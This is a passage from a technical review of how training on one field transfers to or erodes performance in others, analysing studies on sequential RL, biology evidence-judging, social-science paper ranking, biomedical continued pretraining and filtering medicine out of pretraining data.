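| Puzzles (20.2%) | −0.5 / −1.7 | −1.1 / +1.7 | +0.3 / +0.1 | – |

Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. The one large change is in science, where a model trained on science and then on mathematics fell 12.9 points on GPQA to 25.4%, about the score expected from guessing.

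One pair of runs on about 198 questions would be weak evidence on its own, but the effect also appeared in models trained on three fields in a row. All twelve sequences tested included mathematics and science. GPQA scores ended between 35.9% and 39.4% in the six where mathematics came before science, and between 26.3% and 32.4% in the six where science came first. Two runs that trained on a mixture of all the problems at once scored 40.0% and 41.6%, slightly better than training on science alone. So the subjects are compatible, and the loss probably came from later training overwriting what the model had just learned.

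Earlier training can also make it harder for a model to learn a new field. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8% on the logic test, while a model trained on logic alone scored 88.1%. Yang and colleagues do not explain why, and acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of pretraining, shared knowledge and the training process.

The scores in this set of runs don't match the earlier grid. The mathematics copy scores 66.3% in the grid and 82.8% here, and the logic copy scores 97.7% there and 88.1% here. The grid's mathematics figures come from logs kept during training, so the difference may come from separate test runs with other settings, but the paper contains no explanation. The 16.5-point difference in mathematics, on the same test and for what should be the same kind of model, is nearly as large as the transfer gains, so subtracting a score in one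 table from a score in the other would be a mistake.

Mathematics training had a fairly clear effect on science in each set of runs, but in opposite directions. It raised GPQA by 9 points when the model came straight from pretraining, and lowered it by 12.9 points when the model had just trained on science. A transfer gain therefore depends on the state of the model as well as on the two fields. An evaluator usually receives a model that has had a lot of training after pretraining. If its target score falls after training on a neighbouring field, that training may have disturbed an ability the model already had, and the evaluator would learn little about what training on the target field could do. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics fine-tuning, which lowered most scores on MMLU-Pro, had much the same effect.

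### Judging evidence in three branches of biology

In the four-field grid, the form of the questions changed along with the field, so the effects of form and knowledge are hard to separate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) kept the form fixed. In every question, the model is given a hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, and must estimate the probability that the hypothesis is true. The hypotheses come from three branches of biology: how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each branch has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, and about half of its hypotheses are true.

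They started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and replaced the layer that picks the next word with one that outputs a single probability. They then trained it on two branches and tested it on the third. For comparison they used the untrained model and a model trained on all three branches. The share of the full improvement that survives is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{B_{\text{untrained}} - B_{\text{two branches}}}{B_{\text{untrained}} - B_{\text{all three}}} .$$

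$B$ is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a model that answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The formula is nearly the same as the retention ratio used so far, except that the reference model trained on the target and both neighbours instead of the target alone. This makes little difference, because models trained on two branches did about as well on those branches as the model trained on all three, and slightly better in five of six cases. A neighbouring branch therefore seems to add nothing once the model has data from the target.

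| Branch left out | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 0.70 |
| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 0.46 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 0.26 |

The score of 0.254 is no better than answering 50% to every question, even though a retention of 0.70 sounds like a lot of transfer. For genetic associations, the model trained on the other two branches did clearly worse than answering 50% every time. Training on the neighbouring branches beat a constant answer only for gene dependency, and only slightly.

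Igoe and colleagues split the Brier score to find out what had transferred. They sorted the answers into ten bins by stated probability. For bin $k$, let $w_k$ be its share of the answers, $s_k$ the average probability that the model stated and $t_k$ the share of hypotheses that were true. Let $t$ be the share that were true overall. Reliability $R$ and resolution $D$ are then

$$R = \sum_k w_k (s_k - t_k)^2, \qquad D = \sum_k w_k (t_k - t)^2,$$

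and the Brier score is approximately

$$B \approx R - D + t(1 - t).$$

Reliability measures the gap between the model's ratings and how often the hypotheses turn out true, so lower is better. For example, it is small if about 30% of the hypotheses rated at 30% turn out true. Resolution measures how far the ratings separate true hypotheses from false ones, so higher is better. The last term depends only on the questions and is 0.25 here.

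Suppose a model sorts hypotheses into a weak half, of which 30% are true, and a strong half, of which 70% are true, but rates their probabilities too low, at 10% and 30%. Its reliability term is 0.10 and its resolution is 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.31. Raising the ratings to 30% and 70% reduces the reliability term to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21, although the model sorts hypotheses no better than before. Rating every hypothesis at 50% also improves the score, to 0.25, although the model then doesn't sort them at all.

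Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. The table gives the two terms for the branch left out of training.

| Branch left out | Reliability: untrained | Other two | All three | Retention | Resolution: untrained | Other two | All three | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| Gene dependency | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.64 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.00 |
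| Genetic associations | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.58 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 | −0.07 |

The model kept between 58% and 86% of its gain in reliability when tested on a branch it had never trained on, but effectively none of its gain in resolution. The 95% interval for the resolution gain includes zero for drug effects and gene dependency, and is entirely below zero for genetic associations.

Reliability probably transferred because it took so little learning. The untrained model's probabilities were generally too low, and about half the hypotheses in every branch were true, so a model trained on any two branches could learn to centre its answers on 50% and do the same on the third. Igoe and colleagues accept that this even split may explain the transfer. They also found that a simple rescaling of the untrained model's probabilities, fitted to known outcomes, brought its calibration close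 to that of the trained models. The same habit might have made predictions less reliable on a new branch if the share of true hypotheses had differed between branches, for example 10% in one and 60% in another.

Resolution depends on knowing the branch, because the most informative result for a drug hypothesis is the same drug tested in another cell line, while for a genetic association it is another variant in the same gene. The model trained on all three branches had also learned many particular facts about genetics that training on drugs and cancer cells alone couldn't have supplied. Before it saw any evidence about a genetic association, it gave the true answer a probability of 73% on average. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to variants that people tend to inherit together, so that learning about one variant gives the model information about its neighbour. About half of the test associations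 had also appeared in the training data as evidence for other hypotheses, but removing those questions changed the scores only slightly.

The choice of starting score matters here as much as it did for GPQA. The untrained scores above come from a model that answered without reasoning first. When the same untrained model reasoned before answering, it scored 0.324 on drug effects, 0.261 on gene dependency and 0.307 on genetic associations. Measured from these scores, retention falls from 0.70 to 0.60 on drug effects, from 0.46 to 0.31 on gene dependency and from 0.26 to 0.05 on genetic associations. A low starting score makes any training look like transfer, because almost any training will raise it.

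Stronger models could also tell better hypotheses from worse ones, but the probabilities they stated were badly off. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tested as released in the summer of 2026, rated a true hypothesis above a false one about 74% and 75% of the time, against 82% for the model trained on all three branches. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both had Brier scores worse than 0.25.

The study covers one model family at one size, and judging a set of results is a narrower skill than knowing a subject. But the three branches are much closer to each other than physics is to biology, and all the questions had the same layout, so conditions were favourable for the ability to weigh evidence to carry over.

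### Judging research ideas in the social sciences

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested a skill with even less factual content. A model reads a short pitch for a research project, with the methods, results, authors and journal removed, and predicts which of four journal tiers the paper appeared in. Random guessing scores 25%. They built tests in eight fields, with 120 pitches in management and 200 in each of the others, and used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate model for each field. In a side experiment they call exploratory, they tested models trained only on management on the other seven fields.

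The largest model Gong and colleagues trained, GPT-4.1, scored 55.0% on management and averaged 37.9% on the other fields, a drop of 17.1 points. The drop was larger for the three smaller models, at 24.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano, 25.0 for Qwen3-30B and 26.8 for Qwen3-4B. They conclude that larger models transfer more of what they learn to other fields.

That drop is a poor measure of transfer because it compares scores on different tests. A management pitch may be easier or harder to place than one in sociology, whatever the model has learned. GPT-4.1's results also lack an in-field comparison, since Gong and colleagues trained it on only one field. Its 43.5% on economics is not clear evidence of good transfer, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.5% there without fine-tuning.

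We can compute a proper ratio for the smaller models, because they have an untrained score and an in-field score on each test. Averaged over the seven fields, the ratios are 0.15 for Qwen3-30B, 0.21 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.22 for Qwen3-4B. The ratio varies a lot between fields. The next table gives each field's average over the three models.

| Test field | Gain from training on management | Gain from training on the field itself | Ratio |
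|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 14.5 | 29.2 | 0.50 |
| Sociology | 9.0 | 30.5 | 0.30 |
| Economics | 11.8 | 42.2 | 0.28 |
| Business and finance | 4.3 | 27.5 | 0.16 |
| Communication | 4.2 | 36.2 | 0.12 |
| Psychology | 2.7 | 52.2 | 0.05 |
| Public administration | 1.0 | 29.0 | 0.03 |

Public administration and business are arguably the fields closest to management, yet they gained much less than political science. With 200 pitches per test, a gain of 4 points could be luck, but a gain of 14.5 points is too large for that. The pattern of gains across fields was very similar for all three models, but they had the same training data and answered the same questions, so this isn't independent confirmation. Gong and colleagues don't correlate transfer with distance between fields because they consider seven fields too few.

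Malformed answers can't explain these results, because Gong and colleagues took whichever of the four tier labels the model rated most probable. The untrained models scored at or near 25%. The ratios of 0.15 to 0.22 are therefore cleaner than those from GPQA, and lower. The models may still have picked up habits that don't suit the new field. Those trained on management put too many pitches in the second tier, and too few in the lowest, in all seven other fields.

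Psychology has by far the largest in-field gain, 52 points, but almost no transfer to other fields. This may be because two of its four top-tier journals publish mainly reviews, so a model could learn that pitches for reviews belong in the top tier. That would help it in psychology but teach it little about management or economics.

Gong and colleagues also shortened the pitches in the management test to brief statements of the idea. GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, close to its average of 33.1% in the seven other fields. Changing the length and style of the text therefore hurt the small model about as much as changing the subject. Qwen3-30B scored 58.3% after training on recent management papers and 46.7% after training on papers from 2015 to 2020, so training on the older papers produced about 68% of the gain, with a somewhat smaller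 training set. An evaluator whose open data differ from the restricted data in style, date and subject would face all of these losses together.

None of these three studies trains a model on physics and tests it on chemistry or biology. GPQA includes questions from all three sciences, but Yang and colleagues report one overall score, and their science training set also mixes the subjects. Igoe and colleagues stay within biology. Gong and colleagues leave open whether their method would work outside the social sciences. Wright and Augenstein's experiment comes closest of those described so far. It tested a chemistry-trained model on biology and a biology-trained model on chemistry, but only on spotting missing citations.

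## Models trained further on biomedical text

For years, biomedical researchers have continued pretraining general language models on large collections of medical and biological papers. They mostly wanted better biomedical models, but some also tested them on other material to check what the models had lost.

### The 2020 dispute over general text

Developers of the early biomedical models used different amounts of text from outside the field. BioBERT started from BERT, pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and continued on papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. SciBERT's developers started from random weights and used papers from more than one science. In 2020 the researchers who built PubMedBERT argued against both designs. They trained a model from scratch on PubMed abstracts alone and concluded that outside text is of little use, and may do harm, when a field has plenty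 of its own. The researchers behind BioMegatron, a larger model, replied the same year by asking whether a model that starts from general text would catch up with enough further biomedical training.

The dispute was about transfer from general text into biomedicine. Later work provides more evidence about transfer out of the training field, which an evaluator needs when training a model on an open field and testing it elsewhere. Developers now often mix general text into biomedical training, mainly to stop the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

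### What PubMed-only training costs

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BioMamba*, measured the forgetting in fairly small models, with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on PubMed abstracts, either alone or mixed with Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages. Their main measure was perplexity. If $L$ is the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

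$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model size | Further training | PubMed | Wikipedia | Web pages (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | None | 9.39 | 23.29 | 26.51 |
| 130 million | PubMed only | 8.47 | 24.50 | 27.90 |
| 130 million | 80% PubMed, 10% Wikipedia, 10% C4 | 8.41 | 18.95 | 26.51 |
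| 370 million | PubMed only | 9.91 | 28.72 | 21.45 |
| 370 million | 80% PubMed, 10% Wikipedia, 10% C4 | 9.32 | 16.96 | 18.67 |

Further training on PubMed alone raised the smallest model's perplexity by 5.2% on both Wikipedia and web pages. Measured by $L$, the model improved by 0.10 per token on PubMed and worsened by 0.05 per token on everything else. Replacing a fifth of the PubMed text with ordinary text removed the decline without worsening results on PubMed. This is some evidence against training only on PubMed, although the 2020 argument for doing so was about models trained from scratch.

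Yue and colleagues conclude that the penalty grows with model size, because PubMed-only training left the 370-million-parameter model 69% worse than the mixed-text model on Wikipedia and 15% worse on web pages. The 5.2% figures, however, measure the smaller model against no further training. When both sizes are compared with the mixed-text model, the penalty still grows, from 29% to 69% on Wikipedia and from 5% to 15% on web pages, but this is one run at each of two sizes.

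At the smallest size, Yue and colleagues tried 16 mixtures, and 15 of them made Wikipedia perplexity between 1.8% and 8.5% worse than no further training. Only the mixture they chose improved it, by 18.6%. Two other mixtures had the same share of web pages but half or twice as much Wikipedia text, and their Wikipedia perplexities were 23.78 and 23.76, against 18.95 for the chosen one. The change in proportions is unlikely to account for that gap, so something else about how the chosen model was trained or scored probably explains much of the improvement. The 29% and 69% penalties are therefore doubtful, because both use the chosen mixture as their baseline. The 5.2% losses don't depend on it and are more reliable.

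Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. To measure how well the models answer questions, Yue and colleagues ran six multiple-choice tests of common sense, reading and elementary science, but only on the mixed-text models. The average change was between −0.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the size of the model. On the two sets of school science questions, with 570 and 299 questions, no score changed by more than five questions. So training on biomedical abstracts mixed with a little ordinary text neither helped nor hurt noticeably with school science. However, the further training was deliberately gentle, and might not have changed these scores much whatever its subject.

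If forgetting on this scale also occurs in question answering, it would affect measurements of transfer. An evaluator who trains a model on raw text from one field and tests it on another would measure the gain from related knowledge minus the loss from forgetting, so the retention ratio would be too low. Mixing ordinary text into the training data is an easy way to reduce this error.

### From abstracts to hospital notes

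Yue and colleagues also tested transfer to hospital notes, which share most of their subject matter with PubMed abstracts but use fragments and abbreviations. They fine-tuned two copies of each model, one already trained on PubMed and one not, to write the discharge section of a patient's record. They scored the output by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with what the hospital actually wrote.

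| Model size | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | PubMed first, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 4.83 | 8.79 | 9.74 |
| 370 million | 4.50 | 8.96 | 9.22 |
| 780 million | 5.22 | 8.86 | 9.10 |
| 1.3 billion | 5.33 | 9.99 | 10.11 |
| 2.7 billion | 7.04 | 8.87 | 9.39 |

PubMed training helped at every size, and at 2.7 billion parameters the advantage was too consistent across the 500 test notes to be luck. But it helped much less than practice on real notes. Practice gave the smallest model 3.96 points and PubMed added 0.95, while at 1.3 billion parameters practice gave 4.66 points and PubMed added 0.12. PubMed's gain was largest relative to practice in the largest model, where it was 0.28 times as big. Igoe and colleagues likewise found that data from neighbouring branches of biology added almost nothing to a model that already had data from the target branch.

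Yue and colleagues give no scores for models that trained on PubMed and then wrote notes without fine-tuning, so their design does not cover the case an evaluator would face, in which there is no target data. It is also hard to judge from word-overlap scores near 10% whether the notes were medically correct.

### TheBioCollection

In the largest recent experiment, *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 52.6 billion tokens from public databases of small molecules, proteins, genetic sequences, cells and biological pathways. Most of these databases are tables and sequence files, which a language model can't easily learn from, so the researchers rewrote the records as text, added properties calculated by standard software, and turned part of the material into questions with checkable answers.

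Gravity-16B-A3B is a 16-billion-parameter model whose pretraining included no dedicated biology collection, though it had presumably seen some biology on ordinary web pages. The study compares three versions of the model: the checkpoint before further training, a copy trained further on general scientific and web text only, and a copy trained further on the same text plus the new corpus.

Their test has 1,650 questions in 18 tasks. Prompts included three worked examples, except in the three cross-domain tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column below divides the gain from general text alone by the gain from general text and the corpus together. This is like a retention ratio, except that the denominator comes from a copy of the model trained on both.

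| Test domain | No further training | General text only | General text plus corpus | Share of gain from general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 0.223 | 0.410 | 0.513 | 0.64 |
| Proteins | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.407 | 0.54 |
| Genetic sequences | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.468 | 0.17 |
| Cells and pathways | 0.335 | 0.625 | 0.609 | 1.06 |
| Overall | 0.223 | 0.385 | 0.499 | 0.59 |
| Cross-domain reasoning (scored separately) | 0.313 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.93 |

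The "general" text gave about three-fifths (0.59) of the overall gain, but it included 54 billion tokens of papers from PubMed and the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, slightly more text than the new corpus contains. Seo and colleagues credit these papers with much of the gain, so the 0.59 is better read as transfer from biomedical prose to biomedical tasks built from databases.

Some of the gain may have come from annealing rather than from the biomedical papers. Annealing is the final phase of pretraining, in which developers lower the learning rate so that the model settles. Seo and colleagues started from a checkpoint saved before annealing because they believe most of the important learning happens in that phase. Both trained copies went through annealing, but the starting checkpoint did not. A third copy annealed on text without the biomedical papers would have shown how much of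 the improvement came from annealing alone. Rathi and Radford's models, which never saw medical text, allow a cleaner comparison of that kind.

### What the biology corpus added

The corpus helped most with genetic sequences, where general text had given only 0.17 of the gain. In these tasks, the model must find a feature in a stretch of DNA or RNA and return its type, position and letters in a fixed layout. Research papers rarely contain anything like that, but the corpus included exercises of the same kind in the same layout, with different sequences, so part of the improvement comes from learning one type of exercise. Yang and colleagues' logic problems similarly produced a huge gain in their own field and low ratios for every other field.

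Training on the corpus did not improve the average score on cell and pathway tasks. The score for recognising cell types rose from 0.550 to 0.580, but with 100 questions per task, that rise is well within the noise. The score for predicting how cells respond when researchers switch off a gene fell from 0.624 to 0.498, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the corpus's thin coverage of cells.

Much of the improvement came from learning to give an answer in the right form. In the gene-response task, the model has to predict whether each gene's activity goes up or down. The untrained checkpoint gave no valid prediction for any gene, so its score of nearly zero doesn't measure what it knew. The fully trained copy gave a valid prediction for 67.5% of the genes and the right one for 46.8%, so it was right about 69% of the time when it answered, compared with about 50% for guessing. The GPQA scores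 in the four-field experiment also depended on both whether the model gave a readable answer and whether that answer was correct.

On one RNA task, the untrained checkpoint found the right position 79% of the time and the right family 80% of the time, but never got the whole answer right. Training raised position and family to only 84% each, but raised fully correct answers to 37%. On another task, finding where a cell cuts and joins its RNA, the checkpoint started with 82% of positions and 13% of whole answers right, and both reached 100% after training. Some of the gain on these tasks is real learning, since the untrained checkpoint did much worse on several other tasks, but the averages overstate how much the model learned.

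Bad answers can also get high scores on a few tests. The copy trained on general text beat the fully trained one at designing proteins to match a description, by 0.586 to 0.522. Yet only 54% of the general-text copy's designs were free of meaningless repetition, against 93% of the fully trained copy's. Part of the score comes from software that predicts how a protein folds, and Seo and colleagues suspect that this software is too confident about repetitive sequences.

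### Links between domains

The study's cross-domain tasks come closest to testing transfer between fields. Each question takes two steps. For example, the model reads a description of what a protein does, without its name, and must work out which of four biological pathways the protein belongs to. The corpus contained records designed for such questions. These records combine information from different databases about the same molecule, protein or cell.

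Seo and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 0.313 for the untrained checkpoint to 0.507 for the fully trained copy, and suggest that the corpus strengthens the integration of knowledge across domains. But the copy trained on general text had already reached 0.493, which on 150 questions is 74 right answers against 76. The standard error of either score is about 4 percentage points, so a difference of two questions is no evidence that the corpus helped. Nearly all of the model's gain in linking domains came with the papers and annealing.

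The fully trained copy's scores also varied across the three kinds of question. It got 34 of 50 right when linking a protein's function to a pathway, 24 of 50 when linking a protein that regulates genes to a gene it controls, and 18 of 50 when linking a small molecule to its target and pathway. Guessing would get about 12.5 right, so the last score is only slightly better than chance.

The corpus combined every domain, so the design can't show whether learning about small molecules helps with proteins, which is what developers of drug-discovery models would most like to know. Training one copy of the model on the molecule records and another on the protein records, then testing each on both, would address this. Seo and colleagues' tests are already divided as this would require.

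### The cost to general ability

Seo and colleagues also ran five general tests on the two trained copies:

| Test | General text only | General text plus corpus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.8 | 59.7 | −2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.0 | 57.0 | −1.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 77.6 | 76.5 | −1.1 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 70.6 | 70.5 | −0.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.7 | 81.1 | −0.6 |
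| Average | 69.9 | 69.0 | −0.9 |

All five scores fell, by less than a point on average. Seo and colleagues reasonably consider this a small loss, given how much of the training text was biological. The 2.1-point drop on MMLU is probably real. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of 0.4 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The drop is more than three times that.

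The copy trained on 52.6 billion tokens about molecules and cells trailed the other copy most on MMLU, even though that test includes sections on biology, medicine and chemistry. It might have scored higher on the biology sections and lower on others, but Seo and colleagues publish only the total. They also leave out the checkpoint's scores from before this training, so their table compares the two copies but can't show whether either one improved or got worse.

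### How noisy a single subject is

The obvious way to find out whether biology training helps chemistry or astronomy is to compare a model's MMLU sections before and after. How much noise to expect depends on the size of the section. If a model has probability $p$ of getting a question right and the section has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

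College chemistry, one of the smallest sections, has 100 questions. For a model that gets a third of them right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.33 \times 0.67 / 100} = 0.047$, or 4.7 points. A 3-point change is three questions and could easily be luck.

Because both versions of the model answer the same questions, there is a better calculation, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If $b$ questions went from wrong to right and $c$ went from right to wrong, then

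$$\text{change} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If the 3-point rise came from 10 questions gained and 7 lost, its standard error would be 4.1 points, which is larger than the rise. If the model had gained three questions and lost none, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the rise would still be only weak evidence of improvement.

In the BioMamba study's main comparison, PubMed training raised the smallest model's score on BioASQ, a set of 82 yes-or-no biomedical questions, by 12 questions, or 14.6 percentage points. Yue and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with other random seeds. In these runs, PubMed training corrected nine answers and made five others wrong, a net gain of four questions, or 4.9 percentage points with a standard error of 4.6. Most of the original gain disappeared because the model without PubMed training did better in the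 repeated runs. The four larger models had net gains of one to three questions in these runs.

Comparing many subjects makes false discoveries likely. Even if biology training changed nothing, about three of MMLU's 57 subjects would move by more than two standard errors, and a researcher could find a plausible explanation for each of the largest rises. Grouping the subjects before looking at the results greatly reduces this risk. Ten subjects of average size contain about 2,500 questions, which lowers the standard error of the pooled score to about 1 point.

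An effect is more likely to be real if it also appears in a second model trained the same way. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on laboratory protocols, using raw text, worked examples and reinforcement learning. They tested both on three biomedical question sets outside the training task. The smaller model improved by 7.4 points on average and the larger by 10.9.

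Both models improved, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain. It is less clear that the protocols caused it. Intern-S1-mini, a general scientific model that other developers built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, finished only 2.2 points behind on average. General scientific training may therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the gain, though this estimate is uncertain because the two models differ in much more than the subject matter of their training.

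## Experiments that remove medicine and watch biology

Most transfer experiments add text or practice in one field and look for a gain in another. A few researchers instead train a model from random weights on a large body of text with one field removed, then compare it with a model of the same size trained on all the text. The model's score in the missing field indicates how much it learned from related text. Comparing the two models in related fields indicates how much performance there depended on text from the missing field.

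Researchers usually run these experiments to test pretraining filtering, a safety measure that keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. Medicine often stands in for the dangerous field, with biology as the neighbouring field.

### Medicine taken out of the training text

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on a collection of educational web pages, from which they tried to remove medicine and keep biology. They counted as medicine any knowledge useful in a clinic, such as symptoms and treatments, along with human physiology, immunology and medical genetics. They kept biochemistry and genetics that were not related to medicine.

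They filtered the text in two ways. The document filter deleted every page that a classifier judged to be medical, about 18% of them. By their own token labels, only half the text on those pages was medical. The token filter judged each token separately, so it could also catch medical passages on pages about other things. Only about 23% of all pages had no medical tokens. In one version, the model read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them, so the model never saw them.

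Before testing the 1.8-billion-parameter models on exams, Rathi and Radford trained each one on the same set of about 122,000 multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%. Every model therefore had plenty of practice with the format, so differences in that practice can't explain the gaps between them.

The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one built from Indian entrance papers and one from the United States licensing exam. They also did substantially worse than the unfiltered model on the medical sections of MMLU. The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable change in the other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

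They also asked the models common health questions and had a stronger language model grade the answers. They report in one place that token filtering made answers about ten times less likely to be correct, and in another that it made them up to twenty times less likely. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model, which had learned the word "cold" from ordinary text but not its medical sense, replied that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F.

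Another test used a simple classifier to read the models' internal activity. The classifier could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but in small token-filtered models it had much more trouble telling neurology papers from infectious-disease papers. These models could apparently distinguish unfamiliar medical text from other text, but had learned little about the differences between medical fields.

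### Compute slowdown

Exam scores near chance can't show how far behind a model is, so Rathi and Radford also measured loss, the quantity $L$ in the formula for perplexity. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted them into computing effort. Suppose a filtered model uses compute $C_f$ and reaches a loss $L_f$ on medical text. Unfiltered models of several sizes give a curve of loss against compute, which follows approximately

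$$L_b \propto C_b^{-\alpha}.$$

The curve gives the compute $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss $L_f$, and the compute slowdown is $C_f / C_b$. A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute.

Small differences in loss can produce very large slowdowns. If $L_f$ is the filtered model's loss and $L_u$ is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, then

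$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_u}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With a made-up exponent of 0.1, a loss 40% higher means training is about 29 times slower, and a loss 2.4 times as high means it is more than 6,000 times slower.

The slowdown on medical text grew with model size under both filters. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with the document filter and over 7,000-fold with the token filter that blanked out medical words. The filtered models still improved on medical text as they got bigger, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

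The slowdown of 7,000 seems to come from extending the curve well past the smallest model in the series. A compute-optimal model gets training text in proportion to its size, so compute rises with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model performs about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 would match it to an unfiltered model with about 22 million, but the smallest model has 61 million, and the largest used only about 890 times as much compute. The measurements probably support only a slowdown of more than about 900.

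### Did biology text teach any medicine?

The filtered models were trained on all the biology in the web pages, except what the filters removed by mistake, and still scored around chance on the two medical exams. A model trained on neither subject could hardly do much worse than chance, so the biology text can't have added much to those scores. The unfiltered model did substantially better on the same exams, so the retention ratio on them must be close to zero.

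The two filters had very different effects on medical loss, which also suggests that biology taught the models little medicine. The document filter left medical passages in place on pages about other subjects, while the token filter removed most of these as well. If biology had been teaching the models much medicine, the effects should have been similar. The large gap suggests that most of what the document-filtered model knew about medicine came from the leftover passages. In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens at random, and even a small increase in errors made the filter significantly less effective. They also recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from fragments in English documents.

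But the exams are too hard to measure what weak models know. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, which would have trained on medical text but still been too weak for the exams to be informative. So a score near chance is compatible with a fair amount of medical knowledge, some of which could have come from biology.

The experiment defined medicine broadly enough that its filters also removed physiology and immunology, the parts of biology that would have helped most. A student who knows these subjects can work out the answers to some clinical questions. The experiment therefore tested whether the rest of biology, such as ecology and cell biology, could supply medical knowledge, which is harder.

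The other reservation is that a much larger model might reason its way from biology to a medical answer in a way these models can't. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering could become less effective at larger scales, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a field from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful in its prompt.

### Spillover into biology

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the document-filtering experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They ranked web pages by medical content and removed the top pages until 20% of the tokens were gone. Each filtered model trained on the same number of tokens as its unfiltered counterpart, so other text replaced the removed pages.

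Accuracy is often near chance in models this small, so they used a finer measure they call task loss. The model reads a question without answer options, and task loss is its average loss on the tokens of the correct answer. The medical figure is the average over four sets of questions. The biology figure comes from MMLU's high-school and college biology sections, and the general figure from most of the rest of MMLU. Each entry below is the change from the unfiltered model, so a positive number means the filtered model did worse.

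| Model size | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.35 |

For the largest model, a change of +1.27 means the probability it gave each token of a correct medical answer fell, on average, to 28% of its previous value. The probability fell to 64% for biology and 97% for general subjects.

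The last column is the spillover ratio, the damage to the neighbouring field divided by the damage to the field removed:

$$\text{spillover} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{biology}}}{\Delta L_{\text{medicine}}} = \frac{0.44}{1.27} \approx 0.35.$$

The same calculation gives 0.02 for general subjects. Removing medicine therefore did about a third as much harm in biology as in medicine, and almost none in general subjects. This agrees with the small drop in biology that Rathi and Radford found on multiple-choice questions.

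The dip at 224 million parameters probably isn't a real effect of size. All four methods that Glarou and Jaggi tested looked unusually good on general subjects at that size, and all four are compared with the same unfiltered model. If that model was by chance slightly worse than usual, every figure in the row would be too low. They pretrained each model only once, so they couldn't average out this chance variation. The biology test also adds noise because it has only 454 questions. The 113-million-parameter ratio is 0.35 when averaged over four points near the end of training and 0.32 at the final point.

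They also compared three stronger ways of removing medicine. The first is a version of the token filter. RMU, an unlearning method published by Li and colleagues, scrambles a finished model's internal representation of medical text. The method that gives the paper its title, DETER, interrupts pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical pages. RMU and DETER work on top of the document filter. The results at 1.03 billion parameters were:

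| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
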